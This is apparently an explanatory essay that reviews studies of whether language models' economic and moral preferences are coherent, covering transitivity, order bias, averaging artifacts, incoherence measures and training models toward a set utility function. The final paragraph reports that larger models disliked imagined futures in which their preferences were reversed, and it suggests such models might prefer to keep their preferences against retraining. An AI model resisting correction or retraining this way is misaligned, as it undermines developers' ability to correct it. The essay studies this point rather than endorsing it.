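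Changes much smaller than a change in mood can affect a model's choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Every model preferred portfolios with higher returns and lower risk. When two of a model's choices among three portfolios implied a ranking of all three, its third choice agreed with that ranking at least 85.7% of the time for every model, and always for four of them.

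The models did worse when Buchanan and Foster offered them two identical portfolios. On a scale where 1 means choosing each equally often and 0 means always choosing the same label, 10 of the 12 models scored below 0.3, and three of those scored 0.000. Most of the models whose internal scores they could read favored the first option. This bias does no harm when the options are identical, but it can decide the choice when they are nearly equally good. A trader who controls the order could then get a model to swap X for Y and back again, charging it a little each time.

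Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two should not affect the choice between those two, but it did. If the odds between them change by a factor of k, the score on this test is

2 / (1 + k),

so that no change gives 1. The average scores ran from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4, and a score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15. Such a change could reduce a 99% chance of choosing the first portfolio to 87%, which leaves the preference as it was. But it could also reduce a 67% chance to 12%, which reverses it. (This condition resembles Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and differs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of independence, which is about mixing lotteries.)

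Both *Utility Engineering* and Buchanan and Foster averaged out the effect of presentation order before they looked for cycles. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that averaging can hide a lot. They described violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical safety, and asked five models, again without reasoning, which of two violations was worse. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and each model compared every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in total. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each answer instead of sampling answers.

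| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking matches the likelier answer for every pair | 36 |
| One ranking matches, and every answer in it has a probability of at least 90% | 8 |
| The probabilities could come from picking a ranking at random each time | 13 |

The models passed 36 of the 60 sets, far more than chance would produce. One cycle among any three of the seven principles is enough to fail a set, and coin flips would produce a full ranking only about once in 416 attempts. GPT-5.2 did best, with a full ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

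In Goldstein's example, a model's uncertainty among several consistent rankings produces a cycle. The probabilities in that example would meet the requirement that only 13 of the 60 sets met, and fail the one that 36 sets met. No mixture of rankings could have produced the model's answers in the 47 sets that failed the first requirement, so uncertainty among consistent rankings alone cannot explain those answers.

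The effect of order is the clearest fault Wasson and colleagues found, since the order of the two descriptions has nothing to do with morality. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the violations that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in the original order and as the second least bad in the reversed order.

Yet when they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. The following made-up numbers show how averaging can produce such a ranking.

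| Probability of choosing | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reversed order | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the original order, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the reversed order, it has the opposite cycle. Averaging the two gives the consistent ranking A ≻ B ≻ C, which the model doesn't have in either order.

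Averaging may therefore partly explain the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the larger models there also answered more consistently when the wording or order changed. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the study of moral rankings, found strong evidence of cyclic choices only 11 times in tests of ten Llama models. It also pooled the answers from both orders, so averaging may have lowered that count too.

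### Errors that vary

Some researchers use "incoherence" to mean something else. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a powerful AI that goes wrong will consistently pursue the wrong goal or behave erratically. They gave models each task at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter. They define incoherence as

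variance / (bias² + variance).

A model scores 0 if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its typical answer is right and all its errors come from variation between its answers.

This measure requires a right answer, which preferences do not have. Its results can also differ from those of the other tests in either direction. Mr. S. always makes the same choice between any two given jobs, so his choices have no variance, but they form a cycle. Random arithmetic errors give an accountant high variance even if the accountant's preferences are perfectly coherent.

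So the finding that reasoning makes preferences more coherent is compatible with the main result of Hägele and colleagues, that errors were more erratic when models reasoned for longer. Their result held both across different questions, where longer reasoning is partly a sign of difficulty, and between a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget made its errors slightly less erratic. The effect of model size was mixed. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less erratic on easy questions but equally or more erratic on the hardest.

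*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a flaw in the results about size. When each answer is a single letter, the measure for one question is approximately

(share of answers that differ from the commonest one) / (share of answers that are wrong).

If the most common answer is right, the two shares are equal and the score is 1, even if the model makes only one mistake in 30 attempts. A model that gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, another wrong answer 30% of the time and the right one 10% of the time scores only 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, although its answers are far less predictable. A larger model usually gets more questions right most of the time, so its overall score can rise just because it is more accurate. This seriously weakens the argument that AI becomes less coherent as it becomes more intelligent.

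### Penalties for breaking the axioms

Developers could also try to train models to be coherent, and Andrews proposes using representation theorems to do it. A developer would ask the model invented questions, calculate how far the answers are from fitting any utility function or any coherent credences, and penalize the model by that amount. Nobody would need to know the right answers. For credences, the penalty is the sure loss per unit staked.

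For choices among goods, Andrews uses a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bananas and makes these two purchases.

| Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Basket bought | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas | $8 |
| $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas | $8 |

Each time, the model bought one basket when it could have bought the other and kept $2. So it seems to prefer each basket to the other, and no utility function under which more fruit is better fits both purchases. The conflict disappears if we ignore any alternative that would have saved the model a fifth of its budget or less, so the penalty is 0.2.

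A third penalty, from a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests credences and utilities together. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. When rain tickets cost twice as much as dry ones, it buys more rain tickets. That makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather (assuming an extra dollar is worth no more to it when it is richer). When dry tickets cost twice as much, it buys more dry tickets, which makes sense only if it thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. Nobody seems to have tried this test on language models.

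A computer can calculate all three penalties in polynomial time, because it only has to check a finite list of answers. The theorems cover everything the axioms imply for those answers, so if the penalty is zero, some utility function or set of credences fits the whole list, and no further test of the same list can reveal a conflict. The model's answer to a new question may still conflict with the answers on the list.

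Andrews stresses that a coherent model can have terrible goals. A model can also avoid the penalties trivially. If it always spent half its money on apples and half on bananas, it would satisfy Afriat's theorem at any prices, whatever it was shopping for. High scores can mean little when the choices are simple. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 on a measure of this kind, better than people did. The study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

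He also suggests giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether its answers in different roles should agree. This makes the goal easier to reach, but a model that is coherent only within each role can still lose money to someone who trades with it in two roles.

Andrews proposes this kind of training but does not report trying it. The studies he surveys suggest that it could work, at least for beliefs. Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule, and the models became better at updating their beliefs, including on new tasks. Kim and colleagues reduced a different inconsistency in models' predictions by training directly against it.

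For preferences, the most direct evidence comes from Buchanan and Foster. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios by the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. One copy had a target of β = 0.0001 and the other of β = 0.0045. Consider a portfolio with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, and a safer one with 7 and 10. The first target values them at 9.9 and about 7.0, so it favors the risky portfolio. The second values them at 5.5 and 6.3, so it favors the safe one. On portfolio choices that were not in the training data, the two copies behaved as if β were 0.000087 and 0.00456, very close to the targets.

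Training could thus give the same model either of two coherent preferences, both consistent with the axioms. It also nearly eliminated the bias between identical portfolios, raising the score from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both copies. But the more risk-averse copy became slightly less transitive than the original model (0.958 against 0.994), and adding an inferior third portfolio affected its choices more (0.800 against 0.920).

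### How far the convergence goes

Training on one utility function produced the most precise results, but only for portfolios that differ in two numbers. Reasoning before answering has helped with a wider range of choices, though not in every model. The evidence that larger models are more coherent is the weakest, because the gains that Mazeika and colleagues found across 23 models did not reappear in the ladder test. None of the models in these studies was coherent across a broad range of choices. Even the four that were perfectly transitive about portfolios were far from indifferent between identical ones. These results may be out of date for the strongest models, since the newest ones tested were from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

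These gains in coherence came from training or extra calculation before an answer. They also differ from the gains that Omohundro predicted, because no model in these studies lost money, noticed why and changed its own preferences. This fits the view that designers and training processes are a stronger source of coherence than self-reform.

Training may also determine which coherent preferences a model ends up with, since the axioms alone do not favor any one ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities were more similar to one another, even across model families, and they suspect the cause is overlap in the training text.

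They also measured how much a model liked described futures in which its preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models more strongly disliked futures that reversed their strongest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this does not show the models would resist retraining. But if the pattern holds, a model with a few remaining conflicts in its preferences may prefer to keep them, and developers would have to resolve them against its existing preferences.
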